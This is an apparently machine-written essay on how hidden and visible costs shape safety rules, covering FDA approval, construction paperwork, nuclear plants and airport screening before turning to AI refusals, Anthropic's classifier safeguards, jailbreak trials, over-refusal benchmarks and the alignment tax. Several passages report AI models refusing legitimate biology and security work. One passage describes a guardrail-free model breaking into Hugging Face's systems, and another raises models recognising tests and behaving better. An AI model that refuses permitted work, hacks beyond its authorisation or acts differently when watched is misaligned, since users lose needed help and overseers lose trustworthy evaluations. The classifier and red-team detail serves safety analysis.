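In 1962, Congress began to require proof that a new drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) recounts how the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of this law in 1973 and concluded that it had cut the number of new drugs from 41 to 16 a year. The number also fell by 54% relative to Britain's, which makes a worldwide shortage of new ideas a less likely explanation.

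The law's supporters could reply that the missing drugs were the useless ones, and Peltzman tested this in two ways. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. New drugs also held their sales no better than before, though they should have if the law had been screening out disappointing drugs. Peltzman estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. His analysis is weak in using sales to judge whether drugs work, because many illnesses get better without treatment, so doctors and patients can go on buying a useless drug for years.

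Mulligan adds a harm that Peltzman left out. People who can't get an approved treatment often try something else, and the FDA has no authority over many of the things they try. In each month of the Covid-19 pandemic before a vaccine was available, people took remedies that nobody had shown to be safe or effective.

The harm from delay is sometimes visible, however. The GAO, a US congressional watchdog, reported to a House subcommittee in *FDA Drug Approval* that approval took 20 months on average and delayed important drugs. Presidents' annual economic reports cited Peltzman's findings in 1975, 1987 and 1989. According to *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform* (2008), public outcry over slow approvals during the HIV epidemic led to reform. People with HIV knew that they were ill and that companies were testing drugs that might save them, so they could organize. A 1992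 law then let the FDA collect fees from drug companies if it met performance goals for its reviews. Mulligan cites research that found large benefits from this change and little loss of safety.

These reforms confirm that visibility matters, but they count against the idea that caution only grows. Officials loosened the rules once the victims of delay could speak for themselves and Congress had a number for tracking delay. They loosened some parts more than others. Montazerhodjat and Lo found four FDA programs that speed up reviews of drugs for serious conditions, but nothing in the published descriptions suggested that any of them changed the 2.5% threshold.

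### Rules that nobody removes

Companies can also accumulate rules on their own. In 2018, Rae and co-authors used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make work any safer. According to *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), Rae's group thought it builds up in three ways: companies duplicate checks, extend a rule to people it was never meant for (such as applying protocols for high-risk field work to office staff), or turn a simple precaution into a long procedure.

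Rae and co-authors argued that safety tasks accumulate for two reasons. Adding a task is easier than removing one, and incidents and outside pressure regularly prompt companies to add tasks, while few occasions prompt them to review old ones. Removing a rule is also a personal risk for a manager. Deleting a form saves a crew some time each day, but if a crew member later dies, the deletion will look like a cause, whether or not it was one.

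Raheemy and colleagues studied safety clutter by holding focus groups with 29 construction safety professionals and watching work at 11 building sites for about 200 hours. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's summary, *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), gives some of their examples. One participant spent more than 90 minutes each morning filling in overlapping forms. A crew heard the same hazard information in three meetings on one day, all for the same task. A superintendent complained, "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not."

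This evidence is largely what workers and safety staff think is useless, and they may not notice when a form prevents an accident. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries, and they warn that companies that cut too broadly could weaken real protection. They also argue that whether a task is clutter depends on how people carry it out, so the same morning briefing may be valuable at one site and a waste of time at another.

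Because of clutter, both views can be right about the same organization. A building site can add forms every year while its supervisors have less and less time to check scaffolding. Caution would seem to be accumulating if measured by the number of safeguards, but eroding if measured by protection against falls. In North American construction, rates of serious injury and death have stopped declining despite decades of investment in safety management, which is at least consistent with this pattern.

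### How much safety rules added to the cost of nuclear plants

Many people blame safety rules for the rising cost of nuclear power. In the United States, construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although engineers had expected them to fall with experience. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) investigates why, and looks closely at the containment building, a steel and concrete structure that stops radioactive material from escaping in an accident. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

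They attribute about 30% of that increase to direct interference for safety, such as inspections that interrupted construction. Roughly another 30% came from research and development, including a new reactor design. The remaining 40% or so came from other declines in productivity. In a survey at six plants, for example, workers attributed about a quarter of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

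The 30% figure probably understates the effect of safety on this building's cost. The new design needed a much thicker steel shell, partly so that the reactor could cool itself in an emergency without an operator. Changing rules also forced crews to redo work, which hurt morale and slowed them further. But the figure doesn't apply to the whole plant, since the containment building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. It also doesn't measure waste, because the researchers did not estimate how many accidents the rules prevented.

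The timing fits the idea that accidents drive caution. The rate at which crews installed steel and concrete dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident. Regulators demanded more documentation after the accident, and in the same period began stationing inspectors permanently at nuclear sites.

### Airport screening and deaths on the road

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress required US airports to screen all checked bags by the end of 2002. Airports began on different dates, so *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) compared those that had started with those that had not. Screening reduced the number of passengers by about 6% overall and 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On short trips from those busy airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the fall was about 16%. Passengers changing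 planes did not have to go through screening again, and their numbers did not fall, so it is unlikely that some other problem at the airports caused the decline.

Some of the passengers put off by airport screening drove instead, and driving is more dangerous than flying. Blalock and colleagues estimated that screening prevented 3.2 million air trips in the last quarter of 2002, averaging 2.7 flights each. Their earlier research had found about 15 extra road deaths for every million fewer boardings. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 129 deaths, which they call a very rough estimate. Nobody could identify which of that quarter's road deaths these were, so no family had reason to blame airport security.

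The number of unseen deaths is also easy to exaggerate. Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) quotes later authors who put the toll at 500 or more deaths a year and the loss at $32 billion over a decade. The annual toll is about four times the estimate for one quarter, and repeating it every year assumes that travelers never got used to screening and airports never made it faster. Blalock and colleagues expected passengers to return gradually and could not measure the effect beyond the first quarter of 2003.

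To break even on lives alone, screening would have had to prevent about 129 deaths in that quarter, roughly the number of people on one mid-sized airliner. This is a demanding standard, but an attack also causes deaths indirectly. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimate that travelers' reaction to the attacks led to 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in total. Screening that prevented another such attack would also have prevented another rise in road deaths.

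### Refused biologists and security teams

When an AI model refuses a legitimate request, the harm can be just as hard to trace. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher who works with microbial genomes describes asking several models about a way of removing human DNA from patients' samples, which helps laboratories find the microbes making people ill. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and all the other models answered. A molecular biologist scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and the best answers from two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at 85%.

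One question and one grader can't establish which model is better, but the case shows how the harm from a refusal can go unnoticed. The researcher lost a few cents and a few minutes, and got a good answer elsewhere. A less persistent colleague might have given up, and if that delayed a diagnostic test, the patients who needed it would not know that a filter was involved.

Computer security staff complain more loudly about AI models refusing their requests. To defend a network, they have to take malicious software apart and understand how attacks work, so their requests resemble an attacker's. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, calls the time they lose to refusals a "safety penalty". In July 2026, an OpenAI model whose guardrails the company had removed for a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model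 to help investigate, the model refused. Staff had to switch to an open-weight model, and the switch delayed their response. Talos argues that most organizations don't have the skills to switch models during an attack.

Talos also argues that attackers can avoid this penalty by choosing a model with few restrictions. If so, refusals slow only the people who follow the rules. But Talos belongs to a company that sells security products, and its own account weakens the claim. It describes Anthropic's Fable as having stronger hacking skills as well as tighter guardrails, so attackers who can't get past the guardrails lose access to those skills. How much that matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind, and Talos thinks most of the gap in reasoning has closed.

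As with drugs and flights, the effect of a model's refusal depends on what people do next. Some travelers who avoided screening drove instead, and some patients without an approved treatment took an untested one. When a commercial model refuses a request, the user may turn to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards, whose developer can't monitor how it is used. A company that counts every refusal of a dangerous request as harm prevented ignores these substitutes.

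Companies can't always tell which refusals were mistakes, even after an investigation. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days. The people in its published case studies were working scientists who had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be certain whether the users intended harm or were doing legitimate science. If some of them were working on a treatment for bird flu, the benefit lost by blocking them will never appear in Anthropic's records.

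### Who is blamed for what

A regulator and a company can look at the same evidence and make opposite mistakes because they bear different losses. Suppose a new drug would save 500 people if it works and kill 1,000 if it is harmful. Approval benefits the public on average if the chance of harm is below 33%. A regulator who gives deaths from delay a tenth of the weight of deaths from an approved drug would approve it only if that chance were below about 5%. A manufacturer that earned the full value of the lives saved and expected to pay for a tenth of the deaths would sell it if the chance were anything up to about 83%.

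The same reasoning suggests where caution should build up and where it should wear away.

| Decision-maker | After an accident | After a delay or refusal | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug regulator | Inquiries and public anger | Little, unless patients organize | Stricter |
| Construction safety department | Investigation of its rules | Grumbling from crews | More rules |
| Plant manager under cost pressure | Blame, but accidents are rare | Missed targets every month | Looser |
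| AI product team | Blame, if anyone traces the harm | Complaints and lost customers | Looser |
| AI company after a public incident | Scrutiny of every similar risk | Complaints continue | Stricter, at least for a time |

In ordinary times, an AI company is closer to the plant manager than to the drug regulator, who never hears from patients who died waiting for a drug. The company earns money when its model answers, and its customers can complain about refusals, as Anthropic's did, or leave. Falling app ratings are another signal. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that the rating of Google's Gemini app fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after an August update. Users say the update tightened the filters, but the source is an anonymous campaigning blog, and people may have disliked other changes too.

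Harm from a model's answers is also harder to trace than harm from a drug. A patient's records show which drug a doctor prescribed, but an attacker may use several models and not admit to using any of them. The company is therefore less likely to be blamed for a mistaken answer.

The comparison has limits, because customers report only their own losses. A biotechnology company may complain that refusals are slowing its research, but its future patients won't. Even an AI company that listens closely to its customers will therefore undercount the harm refusals do to other people, just as it undercounts the harm an accident does to strangers. Which error is larger will vary by safeguard. Staff who approve a release could think more like regulators, since colleagues will ask who signed off if the model does serious harm, while sales staff may lean the other way because they hear from the customers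 it refuses.

An incident can move the whole company toward the regulator's position. Reporters and officials then know which company to question, and executives can no longer treat the accident as hypothetical. The nuclear industry became more cautious after Three Mile Island, as did NASA after *Challenger*. NASA later loosened its safeguards, while many of the nuclear rules stayed. One plausible reason is that NASA was largely supervising itself under a shrinking budget, whereas nuclear companies could not remove rules that a separate regulator enforced. If so, an AI company's caution after an incident should fade as customers complain, unless someone outside the company can keep the new safeguards in place.

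Caution after an incident can also be misdirected. The Hugging Face break-in gives AI companies a reason to restrict their models' hacking skills, but stricter filters on questions about attacks could make it even harder for the next victim to investigate. Because people learn most from the accident they have just seen, a company might tighten its cybersecurity filters for months while it keeps weakening a safeguard against a rarer harm that has not happened yet.

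## The view that engineering can make safeguards cheap enough to keep

Many engineers agree that visible costs put pressure on safeguards, but they also think a cost that appears on a dashboard is one they can work to reduce. They can find out which part of a filter uses the most computing, replace that part and check the next day whether the bill fell. After enough rounds of this, dropping the safeguard would save almost nothing.

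Break-even arithmetic supports this view. To break even, the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example had to cut the yearly probability of a $10 billion loss by 0.5 percentage points. If the safeguard cost $2 million, a cut of only 0.02 points would be enough. Nobody can check either reduction directly, but the smaller one is much easier for a manager to believe. Lower costs therefore make it less important to measure the benefit precisely.

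The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The 2025 version increased the protected model's computing use by 23.7% and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The January 2026 version adds about 1% to computing use and refuses 0.05% of traffic.

### The 2025 classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. One rule might allow explanations of high-school chemistry, and another might forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic had a language model write example requests and answers for each category, reworded and translated them for variety, and trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples.

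Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype was impractical because it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

Engineers then built the classifiers from a smaller model, wrote many more rules about harmless content and reset the thresholds at which the classifiers block an exchange. Anthropic found that the rules about harmless content also raised detection by over 40%, probably because the classifiers learned to separate harmful from harmless content more precisely. In automated tests, the new system blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model's own training. The four prizewinners in the public trial still got past the system after five days, one of them with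 a universal jailbreak.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled and was not statistically significant. Anthropic estimated the 23.7% overhead from its own price list and a count of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, rather than by metering its computers. An average request, with everything attached to it, was about 19,300 tokens long and an average answer about 600, so nearly all the overhead came from having a second model read long requests.

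### Three changes in 2026

Anthropic's first change was to judge each answer in the context of its conversation. The 2025 output classifier read only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the question. The new "exchange classifier" reads both. In tests by paid attackers, Anthropic found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, but the amount of computation rose by 50%.

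To reduce the computing needed, engineers arranged a light classifier and a stronger one in the two-stage cascade introduced earlier. About 10% of the traffic reached the second stage, and computing fell by a factor of 5.4. The cascade produced only part of this reduction, because updated models and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a threefold saving.

Finally, they replaced the light classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Anthropic's example, a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier, built on the 4-billion-parameter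 Gemma, would need about 8 billion.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the stronger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The combination works better than either one alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing, relative to the rebuilt 2025 design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
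|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate in the first row is 0.073%, although Anthropic's 2025 paper gave 0.38%. The row describes a new implementation that Anthropic built for the comparison. It covers biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones, and Anthropic set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 2025 system had looser limits, one of which allowed refusals to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points on WildChat conversations with several turns. The 2025 figure also measured how much refusals rose compared with an unguarded model in a small sample, while the table gives the share of live traffic that each system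 refused.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is 32% if measured from 0.073%. Engineers can also get almost any refusal rate they like by moving a threshold, so the rate means little unless they report how many attacks the system catches at that threshold. The final step raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050% in exchange for an eightfold cut in computing.

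The saving in computing is better supported. Taking the table's 3.5% of the original 23.7% gives about 0.8%, close to the 1% Anthropic announced. The match is only approximate because the announced figure was calculated for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the one the 2025 classifiers protected. The same classifier accounts for a smaller share of a larger model's computing.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. If the system were as vulnerable as the rebuilt 2025 design, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the prizes and some of the questions between rounds, which makes the results harder to compare. They are still good evidence that protection did not get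 worse while the cost fell by more than 95%, and that is enough to support the argument from engineering.

### What a cascade costs

The cost of a cascade is

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, *f* is the share of traffic that it passes on, and *c*₂ is what the second stage would cost if it ran on everything. Suppose a probe adds 0.1% to computing and a strong classifier would add 20%. If the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's did during a month of live traffic, the total is

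0.1% + 5.5% × 20% = 1.2%.

The same formula explains why Anthropic's engineers went on to replace the first stage of their two-classifier cascade. The light classifier cost about a third as much to run as the strong one, and 10% of traffic went to the second stage, so the cascade cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the strong classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total. In the illustrative case with a probe, it accounts for only about 8%, so engineers looking for further savings would try to escalate less traffic.

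A cascade saves computing but may miss more harmful exchanges, because the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. If the first stage catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Engineers therefore set the first stage's threshold low. The first stage's false alarms use a little more computing, but they lead to refusals only if the second stage agrees.

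The cost also depends on who uses the service. A biotechnology company whose ordinary work looks suspicious might have 30% of its traffic escalated. In the example above, its safeguard would cost 6.1% instead of 1.2%.

Other developers use similar designs. According to Anthropic's paper, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 first use a fast classifier to detect conversations about biology, and only those go to a second classifier that needs more compute.

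### How checking an answer delays it

A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time and normally streams it, showing each token as soon as it's generated. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to generate, but the user can start reading almost immediately. If a classifier has to check the finished answer before the user sees it, the user looks at a blank screen for those 12 seconds. The check itself may take only a few hundredths of a second, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the model to finish.

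Engineers can avoid most of this delay by checking the answer while the model writes it. If the system held back 25 tokens at a time until a classifier cleared them, the first words would appear about half a second late. Anthropic's classifiers score the answer as the model writes, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

A streaming classifier has to judge an answer before seeing how it ends. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. If engineers label every token of the dangerous answer as harmful, the classifier learns to rate the shared opening as equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Anthropic trained its 2026 probe mainly on the passages where the probe most strongly predicted harm, so it can rate the opening as harmless and change that rating later. Anthropic also averaged the probe's scores over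 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

Streaming slightly weakens protection. Anthropic chose a slightly less accurate design for its 2025 output classifier because it made streaming simpler. In Anthropic's test of about 10,000 attacks, 117 answers (1.17%) already contained harmful detail when the classifier cut them off.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking a language model harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. They use another language model to classify each answer as a refusal or not.

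Partial answers make the scoring harder. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* includes a five-step scale that runs from a direct answer to a refusal that lectures the user or ends the conversation. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) describes the scoring for two common benchmarks: FalseReject counts a safe, helpful but incomplete answer as a success, while XSTest counts a partial refusal of a harmless question as an error. A company could therefore improve its FalseReject score by replacing refusals with cautious partial answers, without changing its XSTest score.

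*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of safety training on a small open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The table shows the share of harmless questions each version refused on three benchmarks, and its average score for handling harmful requests safely.

| Training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average false refusals | Safety score |
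|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 0% | 0% | 6% | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 30% | 24% | 51% | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 61% | 44% | 89% | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², no harmless examples | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.3% | 96.1 |

Most methods that made the model much safer also made it refuse far more harmless questions. Adding harmless examples to the safety training more than halved these false refusals and lowered the safety score by only about three points, but the model still refused almost five times as many harmless questions as it had before the training.

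These percentages don't predict how often models will refuse ordinary users, because researchers deliberately choose confusing questions. Some benchmarks also count all refusals, whether or not they were mistakes. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) scored models on 166 requests of the types that leading models usually refuse. Grok 4 scored 51.3 and GPT-5 scored 11.3, where a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. GPT-5 refused more often, but some of its refusals may have been right.

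### How users respond to refusals

Chatbot users tend to vote against refusals. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons and separated refusals on ethical grounds from those where the model lacked the ability or information to answer. The study found a significant penalty for ethical refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reports that they won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for normal answers.

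Votes don't show what users do next, and people who send risky requests may differ from other users. Models choose words with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this to compare users who differed mainly in whether the model refused. In conversation logs from 15 models, Kireyev looked at requests with some sign of risk and checked whether each user sent another message.

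Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, there was no clear effect. A simple comparison would have overstated the loss for Koala-13b at 21 points, which shrank to 3 once Kireyev allowed for the kind of request. The loss for GPT-4 fell from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 9.8 in the January 2024 version.

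These results cover reactions within a single conversation, not whether users later canceled their subscriptions, and many of the users were enthusiasts testing the models. The results also combine mistaken refusals with justified ones. But Kireyev estimates that labeling refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so a company can afford to measure how refusals affect its own users, who may react quite differently.

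The wording of a refusal also affects how users react to it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated refusals below even answers the model had made up. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge different responses to sensitive requests. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Developers can make these changes without letting more harmful requests through, as long as the general information is harmless.

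Users may also accept refusals from a model that is otherwise better. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, which models how people choose between chatbots, finds that proprietary models refuse more than open ones but give better answers and keep larger market shares. If users tolerate the refusals because the answers are better, a company with a strong product can be more cautious than complaints about its refusals suggest.

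### The alignment tax

A separate classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so its drawbacks are extra computing and refusals. Safety training changes the model itself, so it can also make the model worse at other tasks, an effect called an alignment tax. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions lowered its scores on some standard language tests. Mixing ordinary text back into the training reduced the drop. Anthropic researchers found in the same year that small models got worse while larger ones improved.

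Later measurements of how alignment affects performance vary widely with the model, the test and the training method. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that strong alignment lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on grade-school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5. The same method lowered Llama 3.1-8B's score only from 57.0 to 54.7, and both models improved on a test of truthfulness.

Safety training seemed at first to reduce the abilities of reasoning models especially sharply. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60.4% of dangerous questions. They trained it on 1,000 examples in two ways. Training on short, blunt refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but average accuracy on mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on examples with long reasoning about the danger kept accuracy higher, at 56.3%,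 but the model still answered 30.8% of the dangerous questions harmfully.

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the tax by changing the training itself. At each step, a training program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. One gradient, *g*ₛ, would make the model safer, and another, *g*ᵣ, would make it reason better. If they conflict, so that ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative, the method replaces the safety gradient with

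*g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) × *g*ᵣ.

This method removes the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning and keeps the rest. For a small enough step, the adjustment can't make reasoning worse. Real steps are larger, so some loss of reasoning ability can still build up.

In their 14-billion-parameter model, the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge was 73.35 before the training and 73.84 after it. The gain is too small to mean anything, since one more correct answer on the 30-question mathematics contest would raise the average by 0.67 points, but the training did almost no harm to the model's scores. The losses were also small in the other sizes they tested. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.7 points on the same tests, and a 671-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

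The training preserved nearly all of the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning ability, but it also raised the rate at which the model refused harmless questions from 4.7% to 22.3%. A developer who looked only at reasoning scores would miss this and could conclude that the training had no drawbacks. Any claim that a safeguard has become cheap therefore has to account for all of its drawbacks, not just the one its designers set out to reduce.

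### Buying more safety with a fixed budget

Companies may also use more safeguards if each one reduces usefulness less. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and picks the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, or invent measures that reduce risk more for the same loss.

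Suppose a developer will accept at most 5% extra computing for safeguards. A classifier adds 4% and removes 40% of some risk, while a monitor adds 3% and removes 20% of whatever risk remains. Using both would exceed the limit, so the developer chooses the classifier. If engineers then cut the classifier's extra computing to 1%, the developer can use both for a total of 4% and remove 52% of the risk without raising its limit.

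Anthropic chose its thresholds in 2025 in a way similar to this model. It limited false positives and then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. With such limits, making a classifier more accurate automatically increases protection.

Redwood Research thinks the model fits two situations. In one, a developer shares the concerns of safety advocates but is in a hurry because of a competitor. In the other, the developer doesn't share those concerns but will make concessions up to some cost, for example to keep valuable employees who might quit. The model works badly when a company is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company will then choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may not be what reduces risk the most. Redwood Research considers this case plausibly more important and says it now puts relatively more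 weight on pushing companies to accept larger costs.

### Low averages and unlucky professions

Safeguards that add few refusals on average can still block people in some professions often, as with the biologists mentioned earlier, and Anthropic found the same pattern in chemistry. Its 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In real conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the 0.38-point rise across all traffic.

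Engineers reply that these mistakes are due to the limits of small classifiers. Anthropic found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them at the same level of protection. A cascade makes a larger classifier practical because it runs on only a small share of exchanges. Anthropic later reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 sent to a weaker model.

But the probe, the cheapest part of the 2026 system to run, may lead to more refusals of harmless scientific requests. Anthropic found that it flagged more of these requests than the separate classifiers did. The stronger classifier can correct some of these errors, but the probe's score still counts for slightly more than half of the final decision. The paper gives no refusal rate for chemists or biologists, so the overall rate of 0.05% does not show whether they are refused more often than other users. A company could address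 this concern by limiting false positives within each scientific field as well as across the whole service, and publishing the results.

### Who gets the savings

The fixed-budget argument assumes that the safety budget stays the same when safeguards need fewer resources, but managers may cut it. In the example above, if the classifier's share of computing fell from 4% to 1%, managers could decide that 1% is now the normal share for safety. The company would then save 3% of its computing, and the risk would be no lower than before. Rasmussen's observation that people tend to use up a wider safety margin suggests that this would be common.

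Anthropic's last redesign cut the computing for its classifiers by a factor of eight, and measured protection was at least no worse. The results don't show how the company used the computing it saved, which may have gone to other safeguards, faster service or training its next model.

Even if a company keeps all the savings, it has less reason to cut the existing safeguard. Removing the 2025 classifiers would have saved almost a fifth of the combined computing for the model and its safeguard, while removing the 2026 version would save about 1%. False positives would then be the main reason to loosen it. This is a more modest claim than the one drawn from the fixed-budget model, in which engineering adds protection instead of only preserving it.

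This view also applies only to costs that engineers can reduce. Monitoring what models do with their tools was still expensive for OpenAI in 2026, though better design may change that. A more efficient classifier can't recover a contract that a company loses because of its usage rules, or the sales it misses while it waits for safety test results.

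## The view that rare catastrophes need fixed limits rather than weighing

Even for a cheap safeguard, someone has to judge whether it reduces the risk enough to justify its cost. People who favor fixed limits doubt that anyone can judge this for rare catastrophes. They also point out that the company making the estimate benefits from a low number. A company that puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01% instead of 1% can drop expensive safeguards, and events are unlikely to prove it wrong for many years. Supporters therefore want companies to set a limit in advance, either on how much risk they will accept or on how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards, and to keep to that limit even when it becomes expensive.

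Weighing is also awkward when the probability of catastrophe depends on the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers' choices change the risk of disaster from AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. A company that estimates a low risk because its safeguards are strong can't use that estimate as a reason to remove the safeguards.

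### What quiet years can prove

A record without accidents is the most obvious evidence that a risk is low, but a short record proves very little. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is *p* and never changes, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Quiet years | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
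|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For long records, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of years. The $50 million safeguard in the earlier example had to cut the yearly risk by 0.5 percentage points to break even. A manager who wanted to drop it on the grounds that the whole yearly risk was below 0.5% would need about 600 years without a catastrophe to show this from the record alone. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so its maker has about four such years on record.

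Pooling companies' records helps less than it seems to. Five companies with four quiet years each have 20 company-years, which lowers the bound to 14%. But that figure depends on their risks being equal and independent, and the companies build their models in similar ways and face many of the same attackers. It also depends on the risk staying constant, and a quiet year with a chatbot from 2023 is weak evidence about an agent from 2026 that can break into another company's servers.

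A bound of 45% means only that five quiet years can't rule out a risk that high, and the actual risk may be far lower. It would be foolish to ignore other information about the risk, but once people use it, it determines the answer. Someone who starts out thinking every yearly probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely should estimate 14% after five quiet years. Someone whose starting estimate is 0.1%, with a reasonable spread around it, should end at 0.0995%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 100, and it would take centuries of quiet years to settle the disagreement.

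### What near misses, tests and experts add

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a company can get decent data on how often they happen. But it has almost no data on how often one becomes a disaster, and its estimate of the risk depends on that rate. Suppose a company records 20 serious near misses in five years, or four a year. If one in 100 such events ends in disaster, the yearly risk is about 4%. If one in 10,000 does, the risk is 0.04%.

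Tests produce evidence much faster. If a company runs 600 simulated attacks in a day and all of them fail, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of attacks of that kind would succeed. But real attackers choose their own methods, and a success rate in tests is not an estimate of harm. In tests of a model's own behavior, the model may also recognize the test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

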